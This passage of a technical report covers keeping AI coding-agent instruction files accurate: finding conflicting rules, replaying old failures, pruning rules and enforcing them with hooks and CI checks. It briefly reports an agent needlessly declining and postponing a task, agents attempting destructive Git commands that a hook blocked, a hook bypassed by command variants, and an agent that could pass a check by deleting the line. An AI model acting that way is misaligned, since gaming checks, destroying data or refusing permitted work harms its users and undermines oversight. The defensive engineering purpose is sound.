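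*ConInstruct* (He et al.) also measures recall, but on easier material. It adds one contradictory constraint to prompts of about 139 words, then tests whether models can tell the altered prompts from the originals. Results are given as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87.3%, while a detector that always answered yes would score about 66%. Some older models had much more trouble when the two constraints were of different types, such as a required phrase and a required tone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.7% on conflicts within a type and 74.6% on conflicts between types. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was less than two points.

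The annotators had revised any conflict that was open to interpretation, so these scores say little about rules that conflict only under one reading. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, describes such a case. Mitsui's study concerns executable records, which store a decision about a program as an input and the result it should give. It also used a list of twelve rules written as ordinary sentences. One required functions to preserve the numeric type of their input. Another required an exception for invalid input, including negative values and "type violations". Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 then wrote a function, `octagonal_number(n)`, that computes n × (3n − 2):

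1. With only the type rule, both models wrote just the formula, and `octagonal_number(3.5)` returned 29.75.
2. With all twelve rules, both models added a check that rejects anything except a positive whole number. The same call now raised an error.
3. Mitsui removed the other rules one at a time. Without the invalid-input rule, the call returned 29.75 again. Removing any one of the remaining ten made no difference.

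Both models had treated 3.5 as a type violation, although the type rule was meant to allow such numbers. Mitsui then showed each model the list and asked which rules conflicted with the type rule. Neither model named the invalid-input rule in any of its five attempts.

Mitsui also wrote an opposite for each rule and asked the models to match eleven of these with the rules they contradicted. One model matched nine correctly and the other five. Deliberate contradictions may be easier to find than real ones, as planted faults were in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's audits, but one real conflict is not enough to estimate a detection rate.

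#### Rules with no words in common

The two rules in Mitsui's example share no important words. To see the conflict, a reader has to realise that someone may call the function with 3.5, that a model may count this as a type violation, and that an exception would then prevent the function from returning a number. The warehouse service's rules about named files and new tests need a similar inference. The location of the tests connects them, but neither rule mentions it.

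A search for lines with similar wording would find inkline's two component folders but would probably rank both of these pairs near the bottom. *A transfer learning approach for automatic conflicts detection* (2025) goes beyond matching words by training a language model to classify pairs of requirement sentences, but a model given only two sentences still lacks the facts about the project.

Other researchers translate requirements into logic and pass them to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements using Large Language Models* (2025) describes SAT-LLM, which combines a solver with a language model. SAT-LLM found conflicting requirements with a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.83, better than ChatGPT alone. But the solver can only use what is in the translation. If the translation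 omits the fact that tests have their own folder, the solver will find the warehouse rules consistent.

A solver can also expose vague wording. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) have a model translate the same requirement several times and use a solver to test whether the translations are equivalent. If they are not, the requirement probably has more than one reading. According to Mitsui, 12 of 64 requirements for medical devices produced more than one version. The same test might have flagged "type violations" as ambiguous before the rule caused trouble.

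#### The number of combinations

A file with n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of rules that could contradict each other. The median file in Chakrabarti's collection has 39 rules, and the files in Chakrabarti's pruning experiment averaged 111.

| Rules | Pairs | False reports if 1% of pairs raise one | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 741 | about 7 | 9,139 |
| 111 | 6,105 | about 61 | 221,815 |

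Suppose each file has two real conflicts and the detector finds both. Two of about nine reports would be correct for the smaller file, compared with two of about 63 for the larger one, and few maintainers would read through that many reports.

Mason divided Claude Code's prompt into 56 blocks and labelled each by topic and as a command, prohibition, guidance or information. Mason then compared only blocks whose labels made a problem possible, which cut the number of checks from about 15,680 to between 100 and 200. The paper doesn't report precision or recall for this method. The filter would probably have excluded Mitsui's pair of rules, because they have different topics and are both commands.

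Checking pairs also misses conflicts among three rules, such as these:

```
- Change only the files that the task names.
- Add a test for every new function.
- Keep all tests in tests/.
```

An agent can follow any two of the three rules. Without the last rule, for example, it could put a doctest (a small test inside a function's description) in the source file. With all three, it cannot add a function to `stock.py` unless the task also names a test file. Testing rules in pairs also doesn't show which rule an agent will drop. Laddha and colleagues point out that two models can make the same choices in every pair and still differ when three instructions conflict.

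Giving a model the whole file at once, as dos Santos and colleagues did, keeps false alarms from multiplying and lets the model check larger groups of rules, but nobody knows which combinations it checked.

### Testing a suspected conflict

The definition of divergence suggests asking the model for a boundary condition. If it has to describe a task in which an agent could not follow all the rules, a maintainer can judge the task and then try it. This prompt is untested:

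```
Read the rules in AGENTS.md and look at the project.
Describe realistic tasks in which an agent could not
follow every rule that applies. For each task, quote the
rules and give the facts about the project that make
them incompatible. Consider groups of three rules too.
Leave out any conflict for which you cannot give a task.
```

The maintainer can then run the most plausible tasks in a copy of the repository:

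1. Give the agent the task with both rules in the file, for example "Add `reserve()` to `src/stock.py`".
2. Run the same task again without the first rule, then without the second.
3. Check the result against each rule. Here `git status --short` lists the changed and new files, which shows whether the agent added a test file and whether it changed anything the task did not name.

If the agent follows each rule when the other is absent but breaks one when both are present, the rules conflict in that task. If it breaks a rule even when the other is absent, the problem is compliance, and rewording the other rule will not help. If it follows both when they appear together, it may have found a way to satisfy them that the maintainer overlooked, such as a doctest.

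Each version needs several runs. Mitsui found a second decision that the list of rules had overturned. After three runs per version, removing either of two rules seemed to restore it. After nine runs, removing the invalid-input rule had restored the decision every time, while removing the other rule had restored it only four times.

Testing also shows which conflicts can wait. Mitsui tried to cause damage by adding twelve rules that contradicted earlier decisions, but ten had no effect. Only 3 of 51 combinations of task and model went wrong. The tasks were small, unrelated functions, so the rules were less likely to interfere with each other than they would be in a shared codebase.

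Once the team has decided what should happen, it can keep the case as an ordinary test. The line `assert octagonal_number(3.5) == 29.75` fails whenever a model again writes code that rejects 3.5, so nobody has to compare the rules to catch the problem.

### Resolving a conflict

A team should delete a rule when it no longer wants the rule or when the rule duplicates something else. In inkline's case, the Git history should show which folder receives new components, and the team can delete the other rule. If a rule contradicts a linter, the team should change the linter's settings if it wants to keep the rule, and delete the rule if it doesn't. Mason recommends keeping repeated constraints in one place. Overlapping skills can be harder to merge if they come from different plugins, but *One Skill Too Many* reports that a hook can help. When the hook ran as an agent first read a skill, agents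 followed the intended skill's core instructions as well as they did in runs where they had opened that skill first.

When both rules prevent real failures, as with the mine pump, narrowing one is better than deleting it because it keeps most of the benefit of both. Mitsui's invalid-input rule could apply only to negative and out-of-range values, with a separate sentence about which types a function accepts. Extending a rule can also resolve a conflict. If the warehouse service's rule about named files included their tests, the three rules would no longer conflict.

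There is some evidence that stating exactly when a rule applies helps models follow it. In 19 of Mitsui's combinations of task and model, the models followed a general rule 17 times and followed a version with a stated scope all 19 times. In both failures, the model decided that the general rule did not cover the case.

Some conflicts can't be resolved by listing the cases where each rule applies, because no list would cover every situation. All three system prompts that Mason examined told the agent to keep going until it had finished the task and also to ask before acting on an ambiguous request. In such cases, the prompt writer has to state which instruction matters more, for example "If a mistake would be hard to undo, ask first."

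A narrower rule is more dependable than a stated order of precedence. Laddha and colleagues numbered contradictory instructions by priority and told the models that the lower number wins. Even with only two levels, no model followed the ranking in as many as 95% of its usable replies. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3.5-27B chose correctly in 98.5% of the replies that carried out one of the instructions, but in only 87.1% of all usable replies, because it sometimes carried out neither. Zhu and colleagues had more success by stating within a single rule that it overrides existing code, so a specific statement may work better than a general ranking.

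A team can also ask the agent to report conflicts that nobody has found yet, but the wording of the request matters. He and colleagues told four older models to check each prompt for contradictions and ask for clarification before starting. The models asked for clarification on 82% to 96% of the prompts with a conflict, up from 7% or less, but they also asked needless questions on 22% to 53% of the prompts without one. Asking for a list of conflicts in the final reply, as Xu and Wu did for mismatches with the code, should be less disruptive because a false alarm wouldn't stop the work.

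## Deciding which rules to keep, test or delete

An accurate instruction file with no conflicts can still contain rules that are not worth keeping. A team can test whether the current model would behave the same way without a rule. If it would, that is a better reason to delete the rule than the usual argument that agents do worse with long files, which experiments give little support at ordinary file sizes. Rules seem to cost money mainly through the work they make agents do.

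### Success and cost with and without a file

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured whether instruction files help agents complete tasks. The researchers collected 138 bug fixes and new features from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had committed an instruction file. Four agents attempted each task without a file, with the developers' file, and with a file generated by the agent's own set-up command. Hidden tests checked whether the result worked. The researchers also tried generated files on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, an established benchmark of GitHub issues.

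| Compared with no file | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' file | +2.4 points (p = 0.21) | +19% |
| Generated file | −2 points (p = 0.37) | +23% |
| Generated file, SWE-bench | −0.5 points (p = 0.87) | +20% |

The differences in success could easily be due to chance, but the increases in cost are statistically significant. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* gives 19% as the maximum cost increase for developers' files, but that figure is the average over the four agents. For GPT-5.2, the average cost rose by 42%, from $0.38 to $0.54 a task. An earlier abstract included the claim that the files "tend to reduce task success rates", which the revised paper omits.

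The developers' files ranged from 24 to 2,003 words, and neither success nor cost clearly depended on length. The instructions they contained mattered more. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the section on testing from generated files, GPT-5.2's cost fell by 21% on their own tasks and by 16% on SWE-bench, with no significant change in success. A line such as "Run the tests before you commit" adds few words, but the agent then has to run the tests and read the output.

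*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that Codex worked faster with an AGENTS.md file. Codex attempted 124 pull requests from 10 projects, with and without the project's file. With the file, the median run took 70 seconds instead of 99, and the median output fell by 17%. The researchers inspected 50 results for obvious failures but did not test whether the code was correct. They chose files that describe the project's structure and conventions, and pull requests that changed at most 100 lines. These choices may partly explain why the results differ from those of Gloaguen and colleagues, but nobody has tested that.

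*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a third experiment, in which instruction files had no measurable effect on success for Codex or Claude Code across 17 tasks from three Python projects. Codex averaged 32 tool calls per task with or without a file. The agents' near misses came from engineering mistakes, such as retrying after a login token expired instead of renewing it beforehand, and nothing in the instruction file would have prevented them.

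One line did seem to help. It was a warning in the file for opshin, a compiler, that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished 23% sooner. There were only five tasks, so this could be chance. But it suggests that the average effect of a file varies so much between studies because individual lines can either save work or add it.

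### Compliance in long files

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, measured whether agents follow a rule, which the other three studies mostly did not. The file told Claude Code to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the rule, no agent ever wrote it. McMillan varied four features of the file over 1,650 sessions on two TypeScript projects, and a program checked 16,050 functions. These are the main results, from Claude Sonnet 4.6:

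| Feature | Versions | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Line that holds the rule, out of 250 | 2, 63, 128, 187, 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | 1, 2, 4 | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting rule in a second file | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. McMillan also calculated Bayes factors for length and contradiction. The data are about 10 times as likely if length has no effect as if it has one, and for contradiction the ratio is about 19. For position and the number of files, the data cannot rule out an effect of up to about six percentage points.

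The contradiction result comes from a single pair of rules. The target rule was specific and came with a reason, an internal audit, while the conflicting rule was a general request to keep comments out of function bodies. Two equally specific rules might interfere with each other much more.

Compliance depended far more on the task than on the file. It was 84.4% when the agent built one button and 45.1% when it reorganised a sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall during a session, with the odds dropping by an average of 5.6% for each function the agent wrote. At that rate, compliance that started at 75% would fall to about 63% after ten functions. The actual decline was less regular, and one task showed no overall trend. McMillan noticed the pattern only during the analysis, so it needs a separate test. Still, a rule that every function has to obey needs an enforced check, even in a 25-line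 file.

#### More rules for the same piece of work

McMillan scored only one rule, and the extra lines were ordinary project guidance. Studies that score every rule find that compliance clearly declines as the number of rules grows. In IFScale, a 2025 benchmark by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, models wrote a business report that had to contain between 10 and 500 given words. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review of this research, reports that the best of 20 models included 68% of the words when there were 500. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested 10 to 160 rules in different formats and positions. By 80 rules, according to Kutomanov, almost every answer from each of the five models broke at least one rule, whatever the format.

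A score that requires every rule to succeed falls quickly even if the model rarely slips. If a model follows each of n rules with probability p, independently of the others, it follows all of them with probability pⁿ:

| Rules that apply | Each followed 95% of the time | Each followed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 39 | 14% | 68% |
| 80 | 2% | 45% |

In these benchmarks, every rule applies to every answer. In an instruction file, perhaps ten of 80 rules apply to a bug fix, so the number of rules that apply to a typical task is a better measure of the load than the total. Even ten can be difficult to follow. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions from real agent applications, averaging 1,723 words and about 12 constraints each, and Kutomanov reports that the best model followed fewer than 30% of the instructions perfectly. Newer models probably do better.

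Working on a task can also make a model less likely to follow its rules. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026), compliance with formatting rules fell by 2% to 21% when the model had to do another task as well. A prominent reminder restored compliance to between 90% and 100%, but became unreliable when several rules applied at once. A hook could insert such a reminder during a long session, at least for one important rule.

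#### Why the measures disagree

Suppose the warehouse service's file contains "Run the tests before you commit". Following this rule raises the agent's compliance score and its cost, but leaves the success rate unchanged unless the tests reveal a mistake that the agent then fixes. A rule to use the logging library may not affect success at all, because a benchmark's hidden tests rarely check how a program reports progress. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents did follow their files. For instance, agents used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise.

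A flat success rate is therefore a poor reason to delete conventions, but a better reason to delete lines meant to help the agent navigate the repository. Descriptions of the repository did not help agents reach the relevant files sooner, and generated instruction files raised success by 2.7% only after the researchers deleted all other documentation. A team with a good README can leave the README's contents out of AGENTS.md.

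#### Recommended size limits

Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines, and McMillan quotes other advice to stay "under approximately 300 lines". Neither limit matches a drop in the results. McMillan's agents complied slightly more often at 250 lines than at 100, and about as often at 500. The experiment had only a 70% chance of detecting a ten-point effect of length, so a modest decline remains possible. Files of several thousand lines are untested, and all four studies used models at least a generation old.

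Kutomanov's own measurements suggest that no single limit is right. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could follow about 37 word-replacement rules with 95% accuracy, but only about half as many when every word needed replacing. Codex's 32 KiB limit still matters because the agent never sees anything beyond it.

### Replaying old failures

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested whether newer models still need old fixes by repeating five tasks in which agents had once gone wrong, with and without the fix he had added afterwards. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did each task three times in each version:

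| Past failure | Fix | Failed without the fix | Failed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left old skill counts in the documentation | Check at commit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoted a decision that a later log entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Used a long dash, which he had banned, in a cover letter | Check at commit | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Discarded unsaved notes with `git reset --hard` | Hook that blocks the command | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
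| Greatly overestimated how long a job would take | Written rule | Declined the task | Declined the task |

Of the four tasks the agent completed, only the one about skill counts went wrong again. But two of the others did not test their fixes. Both versions of the cover-letter task included a written ban on long dashes, so the check had nothing to catch. In the Git task, no run tried the dangerous command, so the hook had nothing to block. Only the task about the reversed decision shows a model managing without a written rule.

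In the fifth task, the project contained a list of deadlines, and the agent read the real date from the computer's clock. The deadlines looked close, so the agent followed another rule and postponed the work.

A rule may also make no difference because it doesn't work. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, gave time estimates that were at least double the true time in two of three runs with the rule and two of three without it. Deleting such a rule would leave the problem in place, so the maintainer should reword it or replace it with a check.

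The replays do not prove that newer models avoid these failures, because the original failures happened with Claude Opus models and in another company's agent. The reconstructed requests may also have lacked whatever caused the original failure.

#### How to run a replay

1. Find a task that could trigger the failure. A rationale comment or the commit that added the rule may describe one.
2. Make two copies of the project that differ only in the rule. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi went back to the commit before each fix and added only the fix to the second copy. To judge a rule today, it is better to copy the current project and remove the rule from one copy, since a newer rule may now do the same job.
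3. Remove anything that reveals the experiment, such as a commit message about the rule. If the project contains dates, run the agent under a false system clock, for example with the program libfaketime.
4. Give the agent the same request in both copies, without a chat window, and start from a fresh copy for each run.
5. Check whether each run reached the point where the failure could occur, and leave out those that did not.
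6. Score the results with a program if possible. Kutomanov cites an experiment with ten simultaneous instructions in which a judge model accepted 66% of the answers as fully compliant, while a program accepted 21%.
7. Repeat the test with other tasks and with each model that the team uses.

These commands make two copies for testing a rule in the warehouse service. Neither copy has the project's history or a connection to its server:

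```
for c in a b; do
  mkdir ../$c
  git archive HEAD | tar -x -C ../$c
done

# remove the rule from copy b only
sed -i '/Change only the files/d' ../b/AGENTS.md

for c in a b; do
  git -C ../$c init -q
  git -C ../$c add -A
  git -C ../$c commit -qm "Start"
done
```

The maintainer then asks the agent in each copy to fix a typo in `stock.py`. A script can use `git status --short` to count the runs that touched any other file.

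Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's 30 main sessions took 10 minutes and cost about $3.55, or 12 cents each. The larger tasks that Gloaguen and colleagues ran with Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged between $1.15 and $1.33 each.

#### How many runs are enough

Three runs without a failure are weak evidence. If the agent fails with probability p in each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this chance is 5%:

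p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs | Failure rate could still be as high as | Cost at 12 cents a run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | $0.36 |
| 10 | 26% | $1.20 |
| 30 | 10% | $3.60 |
| 59 | 5% | $7.08 |
| 299 | 1% | $35.88 |

Three runs without the mistake are too few to distinguish a model that never makes it from one that makes it half the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the model makes the mistake less than 5% of the time takes 59 runs without it.

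Evidence that a rule works needs the same caution. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) reports no repeated failures in 11 sessions after a team added rules against them. If every session could have triggered a given failure, its rate could still be as high as 24%. The paper also has no comparison without the rules, so the failures might have stopped anyway. Even the clearest result in the replays, 3 failures out of 3 without the check and 0 out of 2 with it, has a one-sided p-value of 0.10.

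The formula covers only the task that was repeated. Fifty-nine clean typo fixes are little evidence of whether the agent would reformat unrelated files while adding a feature. Khatri's simulations show how much the choice of tasks matters when the outcome is overall success. Detecting a ten-point difference would take roughly 120 to 200 tasks, far more than most teams could prepare for one rule. A replay is practical because it checks for one specific failure that a script can detect.

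### Scoring and pruning files automatically

A program can also test many versions of a whole file and keep the best. *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, RuleEvolve. It keeps five versions of a rule file. In each round, a language model writes 20 variations of them, an agent attempts ten programming tasks with each variation, and the program keeps the five versions with the best scores. Ten rounds take about 2,000 agent runs.

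The score is higher when the agent's code is shorter, measured by average length in characters. It subtracts 3,000 times any drop in the share of tasks solved compared with having no rules. On BigCodeBench, a set of Python programming tasks, GPT-5.3 Codex's average solution shrank from 1,410 characters without rules to 453 with the evolved rules, while the share solved rose from 46% to 49%. On 100 larger tasks from SWE-bench, an older model solved 34% with the evolved rules and 33% with none. It solved 19% with a handwritten set of general Python rules from a public collection, though these were not written for the projects in the test.

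Such a system keeps only what its score rewards. The share of code files with docstrings, descriptions that explain a function to human readers, fell from 47% to 1%. The penalty for failed tasks is also weak. One extra failure in ten tasks carries a 300-point penalty, so saving 957 characters per solution would have outweighed three extra failures. The success rates mostly held up anyway, but a team using such a score should set a minimum success rate for every version.

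Small test batches can also hide the value of rules for rare tasks. If a rule matters in 1% of tasks, a random batch of ten has only about a 10% chance of including such a task, so the rule would look useless in most rounds.

Jiang and colleagues also removed groups of sections from one evolved file to see what each group contributed. The whole file shortened the average solution by 587 characters, but the effects of the separate groups added up to only 325. The rest presumably came from overlapping sections. Four sections on working procedure had almost no effect on length, but that is no reason to delete them if they are meant to stop the agent from committing untested code.

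Automatic improvement can also fit a file too closely to the practice tasks. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites research by Wang and colleagues in which automatic improvement often failed to beat simple methods on new tasks. A team should therefore compare the final file with the original on tasks the system never used, and read what the system deleted.

### A decision procedure for one rule

No study has tested a complete procedure for reviewing rules, but the evidence supports this order:

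1. **Correct** the rule if the project has outgrown it, since agents do better with a corrected line than with none. If the team no longer wants what the rule asks for, delete it. A test would add nothing.
2. **Set it aside** if it guards against a rare and costly failure or concerns safety. Such rules need the separate treatment described below.
3. **Turn it into an enforced check** if a program can tell whether the agent has complied. According to Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, a system called ContextCov raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3% by converting written instructions into checks. The written line can go if the error message explains what to do, unless agents would fail the check in most sessions and waste an attempt each time.
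4. **Move it to a skill** if only some tasks need it. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes a system that condensed 461 findings from failed runs into 15 such documents and loads only those relevant to the current request. The agent has to load the right skill, so this suits procedures better than rules that must never fail.
5. **Narrow it** if it forbids more than the failure it was meant to prevent. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents* reports that agents followed specific rules more reliably than general ones, though without a controlled comparison.
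6. **Test** what is left with a replay, and **delete** the rule if it makes no difference. If the failure occurs with and without the rule, reword the rule or look for a check.

Testing every remaining rule would take too long, so a maintainer has to choose which ones to test. *Harness-IF* labels each of its rules as aligned with, against or neutral to what models do unprompted, and these labels are a useful way to sort the rules in an instruction file. Among the aligned rules, those that cause extra work, such as repeated test runs, are worth testing first because deleting them saves the most work. A rule is not worth testing when the failure it is meant to prevent would be trivial to fix in review.

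For the warehouse service, the decisions might be:

| Rule | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Use print() for progress messages | Correct | The project now uses the logging library |
| Run the tests before you commit | Enforced check | A hook can run the tests before each commit |
| Follow these nine steps to publish a release | Skill | Few sessions involve a release |
| Change only the files that the task names | Narrow, then test | The team wanted to prevent unrelated reformatting and welcomes new tests |
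| Add a test for every new function | Test | Current models may do this unprompted |
| Give variables clear names | Delete | Models usually do this, and a bad name is easy to fix |

#### Rare, costly failures and safety rules

Replays cannot justify deleting a rule against a rare disaster. Suppose that without the rule, an agent would delete production data in one session out of 1,000, at a cost of $10,000. If the rule always works, it saves an average of $10 per session, far more than it costs to load one line. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate without the rule is below one in 1,000 would take 2,995 clean runs, and even a rate of one in 2,000 would cost an average of $5 per session.

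These rules should stay in the file whatever a few replays show, and a person should approve any change to them. An enforced check should back them up wherever possible. The team should test them only in an isolated copy with no access to real data or accounts.

Checks need tests as well. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's hook detected dangerous commands by matching their text. It blocked a harmless edit that only quoted such a command, and it missed `git -C <path> reset --hard` because the extra option came between `git` and `reset`. A team should test each check with several forms of the forbidden command and a few harmless commands that resemble it.

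A maintainer can learn more about rare failures from a log of what the checks block in ordinary work than from a few replays. No replay attempted the destructive Git command, but in 74 logged sessions over about three and a half weeks, the same hook stopped all four attempts to overwrite the shared Git history by force and 13 of 19 commands that would have deleted whole folders. Some of those deletions may have been harmless, but the maintainer can examine these real cases before deciding whether the protection is still needed.

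## Keeping a file correct as the project changes

A corrected file stays accurate only until the next rename or upgrade that affects it. To keep it correct, a team must decide who may edit it, what a new rule must include, which events should trigger a review and what runs automatically. Nobody has compared complete maintenance routines in an experiment. Most published advice comes from vendors and from teams describing their own practice, and the best measurements are of enforced checks.

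### Who may edit the file

A change to AGENTS.md affects every later session of everyone on the team, so it needs at least as much review as a change to the code. On GitHub, a CODEOWNERS file can assign that review:

```
# .github/CODEOWNERS
AGENTS.md    @warehouse/maintainers
CLAUDE.md    @warehouse/maintainers
/.claude/    @warehouse/maintainers
```

The first two patterns also match files in subdirectories. GitHub requests a review from the owners whenever a pull request changes one of these files, but it blocks the merge only if the branch rules require their approval.

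Hassanzadeh Aliabadi lets his agents add log entries freely but makes them ask before they edit a rule file, a skill or a check. A team can be more relaxed about descriptions of the project, since any reviewer can check a new file path against the project itself. Someone who can speak for the team should approve rules.

### What a new rule should state

Anthropic suggests adding a line when Claude repeats a mistake, when a code review catches something Claude should have known, or when a new teammate would need the same information. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, a paper from a Microsoft team, bases the decision on whether the mistake could plausibly recur in a different context. Waiting for a second occurrence keeps one-off mistakes out of the file, but a mistake that destroys data should get a rule the first time.

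The Microsoft team records each rule's scope, reason and date, and the review comment that prompted it. Scope is easy to leave out. The team's only recorded conflict was between a rule that required agents to dispose of every disposable object and one that prohibited disposing of web clients supplied by a factory. Narrowing the first rule resolved it. In Mitsui's tests, too, the models broke written rules only where the scope was left open.

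For the warehouse service, a pull request that adds a rule might include this form:

```
Rule:          Use the logging library for progress messages.
Applies to:    everything in src/
Except:        scripts/, where a person reads the output
Prompted by:   review of pull request 212
Trigger task:  "Add a progress message to the stock import"
Check:         Ruff rule T201, which rejects print()
Review when:   the team changes its logging library
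```

Only the first three lines need to reach the agent. The rest can go in a rationale comment or the commit message, and a later maintainer can replay the trigger task.

### What should prompt a review

| Event | Lines to reread | How to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone moves or renames code | Paths, names and layout | A script at commit time |
| The team upgrades a dependency | Versions, commands and conventions tied to that library | A search for the library's name in the same pull request |
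| The team switches to a new model | Rules that correct the old model's habits | Replay tests |
| An agent repeats an error | The rule against that error, if there is one | A reviewer or user reports it |

The best time to update the file for a rename or upgrade is in the pull request that makes the change, while the author still knows what changed. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi uses a hook that runs after an edit and reminds the agent which documents usually need a matching change. At Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, an AI code reviewer flags changes that suggest AGENTS.md needs updating, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare* (2026).

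After a repeated error, people often add a second, more forceful rule. Anthropic's troubleshooting advice starts with other causes:

1. Run `/context all` to see whether Claude Code loaded the file. A nested CLAUDE.md does not appear there, because it loads later. If the nested file is too long, with a limit of 40,000 characters for a 200,000-token context window, the agent receives only the beginning.
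2. Look for a contradicting instruction, including Claude Code's own instructions on commits and pull requests, which a setting can turn off.
3. Make the rule more specific.
4. If something has to happen at a fixed point, such as after every edit, write a hook.

The rule may also never have been in a file. When Claude Code compresses a long conversation, it reloads the top-level CLAUDE.md from disk, but an instruction given only in the chat can disappear.

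### What runs at commit time and on a schedule

Quick, exact checks can run on every commit. A model can review each pull request for changes that make statements in the file wrong, and an audit of the whole file can run monthly. Claude Code's `/doctor prompt-audit` command audits the file for missing files and commands, contradictions, and instructions written for older models. It proposes edits but changes nothing until the user agrees.

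*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), OpenAI's account of a codebase written entirely by Codex, describes a similar routine with much less human review. A small team started the product in an empty repository in August 2025, and five months later it had about a million lines of code and 1,500 merged pull requests. The team first tried one large AGENTS.md, but the file left less room for the task, filled up with stale rules and was hard to check automatically.

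The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to documents in a `docs/` folder. Linters and automated jobs check that these documents are current and link to each other. A recurring "doc-gardening" agent looks for documents that no longer match the code and opens pull requests to correct them. When a written rule isn't enough, the team turns it into code.

Moving facts from AGENTS.md to `docs/` shortens the file, but somebody still has to keep just as many facts correct. Their accuracy therefore depends on the checks and the recurring agent. Lopopolo doesn't report how many stale statements either found, and warns against expecting the same autonomy in a repository without similar investment.

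| Setting | Who approves changes to instructions | Automatic checks | Regular review |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's product team | Human review is optional | Linters and jobs that test the documents | An agent that corrects stale documents |
| Microsoft team | Colleagues, through pull requests | A format check at the start of each session | Periodic search for overlapping rules |
| Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository | The owner | 17 checks at each commit | Monthly audit by a model |
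| Claude Code, as its maker advises | The user | Hooks that the user writes | Periodic review, by hand or with the audit command |

Optional review is riskier for instructions than for most code because a wrong line that one agent writes becomes an instruction to every later agent, and it may not cause any test to fail.

Cloudflare applies automatic review on a larger scale. It generated AGENTS.md files for about 3,900 repositories and sent each to the responsible team as a merge request, according to sysdesign-wiki. Cloudflare says that up to seven specialised AI reviewers examine a merge request, checking documentation and compliance with the company's engineering rules, among other things. Reimann reports in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* that in four months the code reviewer flagged nearly 250,000 deviations from those rules and blocked 16,000 merges. These figures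 don't measure how often the reviewer was right.

### An enforced check, from rule to corrected file

Suppose the warehouse service's AGENTS.md contains the rule "When you move a folder, update this file." An agent may forget, but a script can test the result. This one takes every path in backticks and looks for it among the files in the commit:

```
#!/bin/sh
# .githooks/pre-commit
status=0
for p in $(git show :AGENTS.md |
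           grep -oE '`[A-Za-z0-9_.-]+/[A-Za-z0-9_./-]*`' |
           tr -d '`'); do
  if [ -z "$(git ls-files -- "$p")" ]; then
    echo "AGENTS.md names $p, which is not in the project."
    echo "Find where it moved and correct the line."
    status=1
  fi
done
exit $status
```

1. A developer asks an agent to move the API handlers to `src/routes/`. The agent moves the folder, corrects the imports and runs the tests, which pass. It does not touch AGENTS.md.
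2. The agent tries to commit. Git runs the script, which finds no files in `src/api/handlers/` and exits with an error, so Git cancels the commit.
3. The agent receives the script's message as the output of its command.
4. It changes the line in AGENTS.md to `src/routes/` and commits again. This time the script finds the folder and the commit succeeds.

The message a check prints matters because the agent acts on it. Lopopolo's team includes repair instructions in the error messages of its own linters. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's check for outdated skill counts printed the lines that were wrong and the correct count, and the agent then corrected every number. With the check in place, the team can probably delete the written rule.

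Each developer has to activate the hook once with `git config core.hooksPath .githooks`, and `git commit --no-verify` skips it. Running the same script on every pull request checks changes that the hook missed for either reason. The script will wrongly flag a folder that only the build creates, and it will miss a move that leaves one file behind. An agent could also make the check pass by deleting the line, so a reviewer should still read the change.

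Asking an agent to write tests from the rule is less dependable. Mitsui had models generate 600 test suites from requirements that left one decision open. In 42.7% of the suites, no test distinguished between the two possible readings. A team that has chosen a reading should supply an input for which the two readings give different results.

### How much checks improve compliance

ContextCov converts a whole instruction file into checks. As Reshabh Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, describes it, the system keeps each rule's headings, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" does not apply to the rest of the project. A model then sorts the rules by what they govern:

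- **Commands:** a small script intercepts the command before it runs. An agent that tries a forbidden `npm run compile` gets an error that quotes the rule.
- **Source code:** a check searches the parsed code for forbidden patterns.
- **Architecture:** a check examines which modules import which.
- **Design principles:** a model judges the change and can only issue a warning.

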